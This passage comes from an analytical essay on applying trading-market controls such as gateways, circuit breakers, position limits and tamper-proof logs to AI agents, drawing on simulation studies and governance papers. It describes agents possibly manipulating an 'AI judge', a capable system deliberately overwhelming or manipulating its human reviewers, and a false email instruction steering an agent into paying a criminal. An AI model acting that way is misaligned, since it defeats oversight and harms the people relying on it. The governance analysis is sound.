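The remedy is to make the safe harbor depend on the worst harm a single output could plausibly cause. Aguirre mentions a precedent in the transport of hazardous materials, where companies face strict liability for very dangerous cargo, including explosives and infectious agents. It would be odd for a company that transported a virus to face stricter liability than one whose software designed it.

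### Proposals to apply trading controls to AI agents

Several researchers and commentators want to use trading controls on AI agents, including agents that do not trade. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) argues from the market-access rules that any system with authority to place orders needs limits, controlled access, monitoring and review. It recommends keeping the limits on an agent's decisions separate from the part that makes those decisions, so that the agent can't change the limits, and having another independent part record what happened. The rules for human oversight must also specify what a person can decide and how long they have to decide.

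Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind go much further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They expect that many limited agents working together could eventually have the abilities of a general AI, even if no single agent did. They propose confining the agents to an artificial market with its own rules, which recreates most of the features that trading controls rely on.

| Feature of trading | Proposed equivalent for AI agents |
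|---|---|
| Gateway | A sandbox (an isolated environment) with monitored, restricted channels to the outside |
| Outputs a machine can check | Automated contracts, with an "AI judge" for results that fixed rules can't assess |
| Tolerable pause | Circuit breakers that can slow one agent or pause all nonessential activity |
| Repairable harm | Deposits that can go to the injured party |
| Accountable firm | A cryptographic identity tied to the agent's legal owner |
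| Complete records | A log that nobody can alter afterward |
| Small failures to learn from | Trials that start with narrow, controllable uses |
| Own losses | An agent forfeits its deposit after malicious or negligent acts |

The AI judge is the weakest substitute because an agent might be able to manipulate a judge that reads its work, whereas a trader can't persuade a price collar to let an order through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the judges would need protection from manipulation. They also describe a "leakage problem", which is that the agents are economically useful only if they can affect the outside world, yet every channel that lets them do so is a possible route to serious harm.

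*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Nenad Tomašev, treats high-frequency trading as a warning. If people use AI agents to negotiate for them, each person gains from having a faster agent, which could lead to "high-frequency negotiation" that nobody can follow. One remedy in the later paper is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. Judging by Canada's charge on trading messages, such a tax would reduce traffic but could also make useful transactions more expensive.

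The clearest test of the transferred controls still comes from trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* gave three language models 108 market situations each and recorded what they did. It then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded as the models had, each starting with 300 shares. It tested two controls that worked outside the language model. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The other capped each agent's holdings and stopped any agent that had lost more than 3% of a full position. The table shows the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 runs, with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model.

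| | Fake headline | Moderate sale by an outsider | Sale large enough to cause a 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without the controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with both controls | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The controls almost eliminated the extra damage, although the simulated market was simple and its designers chose both the shocks and the controls. The freeze also produced false alarms, stopping the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. That many interruptions might be acceptable in trading but would be dangerous for a system that has to keep working.

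Selling an agent's shares once it had lost 3%, instead of just stopping the agent, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Stopping the agent worked because a trader can safely do nothing, whereas a system that runs a power grid or supplies a patient's insulin can't safely stop for long.

Existing designs often lack even these limits. The researchers examined the code of seven published trading agents and found that none used anything outside the language model to enforce a limit on positions or losses. None of the seven could send orders to a broker. If someone connected them to one, the broker's checks would apply.

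*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests those checks in a simulator. It gives agents legitimate tasks, such as completing an order, and records what happens when different controls are placed between the agent and the market. For example, a cap on an agent's total unfilled orders can prevent problematic behavior but may also block useful trading. The study measures both effects, which regulators rarely do for existing firms.

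It is less clear who would answer for an agent, even in trading, where the rules depend on knowing who is responsible. In June 2026 eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman how responsibility is divided between brokers and AI developers when agents trade for private investors, and whether Congress needs to act (Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026)).

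### Are an agent's actions too varied to limit?

A trading program can only place, change and cancel orders, while an agent in an office may write code, email customers and pay invoices. *Useful Is Not Governable*, by the blogger meelod, points out that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, but its equivalent for an agent depends on the setting. Markets also measure harm continuously in prices. A misleading medical summary or an unfair hiring decision has no price that could trigger a halt.

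This is a serious objection to copying the trading rules, but a company can respond by restricting what the agent can do. Suppose it gives an office agent three tools and no other access to its computers. The agent can pay approved suppliers up to €500 at a time and €2,000 a day. It can read the sales database but not change it. It can draft emails to customers, but an employee has to send them. Every action then passes through one of three gateways, however general the language model is.

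The payment tool can be checked almost exactly as a broker checks orders, because a payment is a few numbers. If a false instruction in an email persuades the agent to pay a criminal, the list of approved suppliers blocks the payment. The email tool is harder to control. A limit can count messages, but it can't determine whether one contains a trade secret. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single malicious instruction could make an assistant contact huge numbers of people or delete data. A restricted interface can put a gateway in front of any action, but a machine still can't check some of the actions that reach it.

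The employee's approval fills that gap only if the employee has time to read the drafts. meelod argues that approval is only for show when an exhausted worker clicks through a long queue because the system is usually right. Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings in much the same way. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

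Restrictions also tend to weaken over time. A company connects one more database or automates the final click to save effort, and meelod observes that no single change seems reckless. If the office agent can later run any code it writes, it may be able to do things that none of its three tools allowed. A trading firm has less opportunity to make this mistake because an exchange accepts only certain kinds of message.

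### Premise 4: do the conditions exist elsewhere?

Outside trading, these features exist in part, mainly in systems that act by sending commands. A grid controller and an insulin pump both have gateways that can block extreme commands. An AI agent can have one too if its owner restricts its tools and keeps them restricted. The basic method of trading oversight, placing a simple limit outside a complicated program, transfers well to these cases.

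The rest of the regime transfers less easily. Trading rules rely heavily on stopping the program, and many other systems can't stop safely unless something else takes over. Trading regulators also let firms test their own programs and choose their own limits. That is easier to defend when firms lose money from their own mistakes and failures are small enough to correct than when failures harm patients or leave people without power.

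The premise fails for a biological design tool because of the nature of the tool itself. A regulator could create accountability by licensing developers, and could require records if the tool ran only on the developer's computers. It could also require DNA suppliers to screen every order. But no licensing rule can make a dangerous design easy to recognize, or recall the design once someone has a copy. Before the tool produces anything, regulators have to decide who may use it and whether the developer may release it at all.
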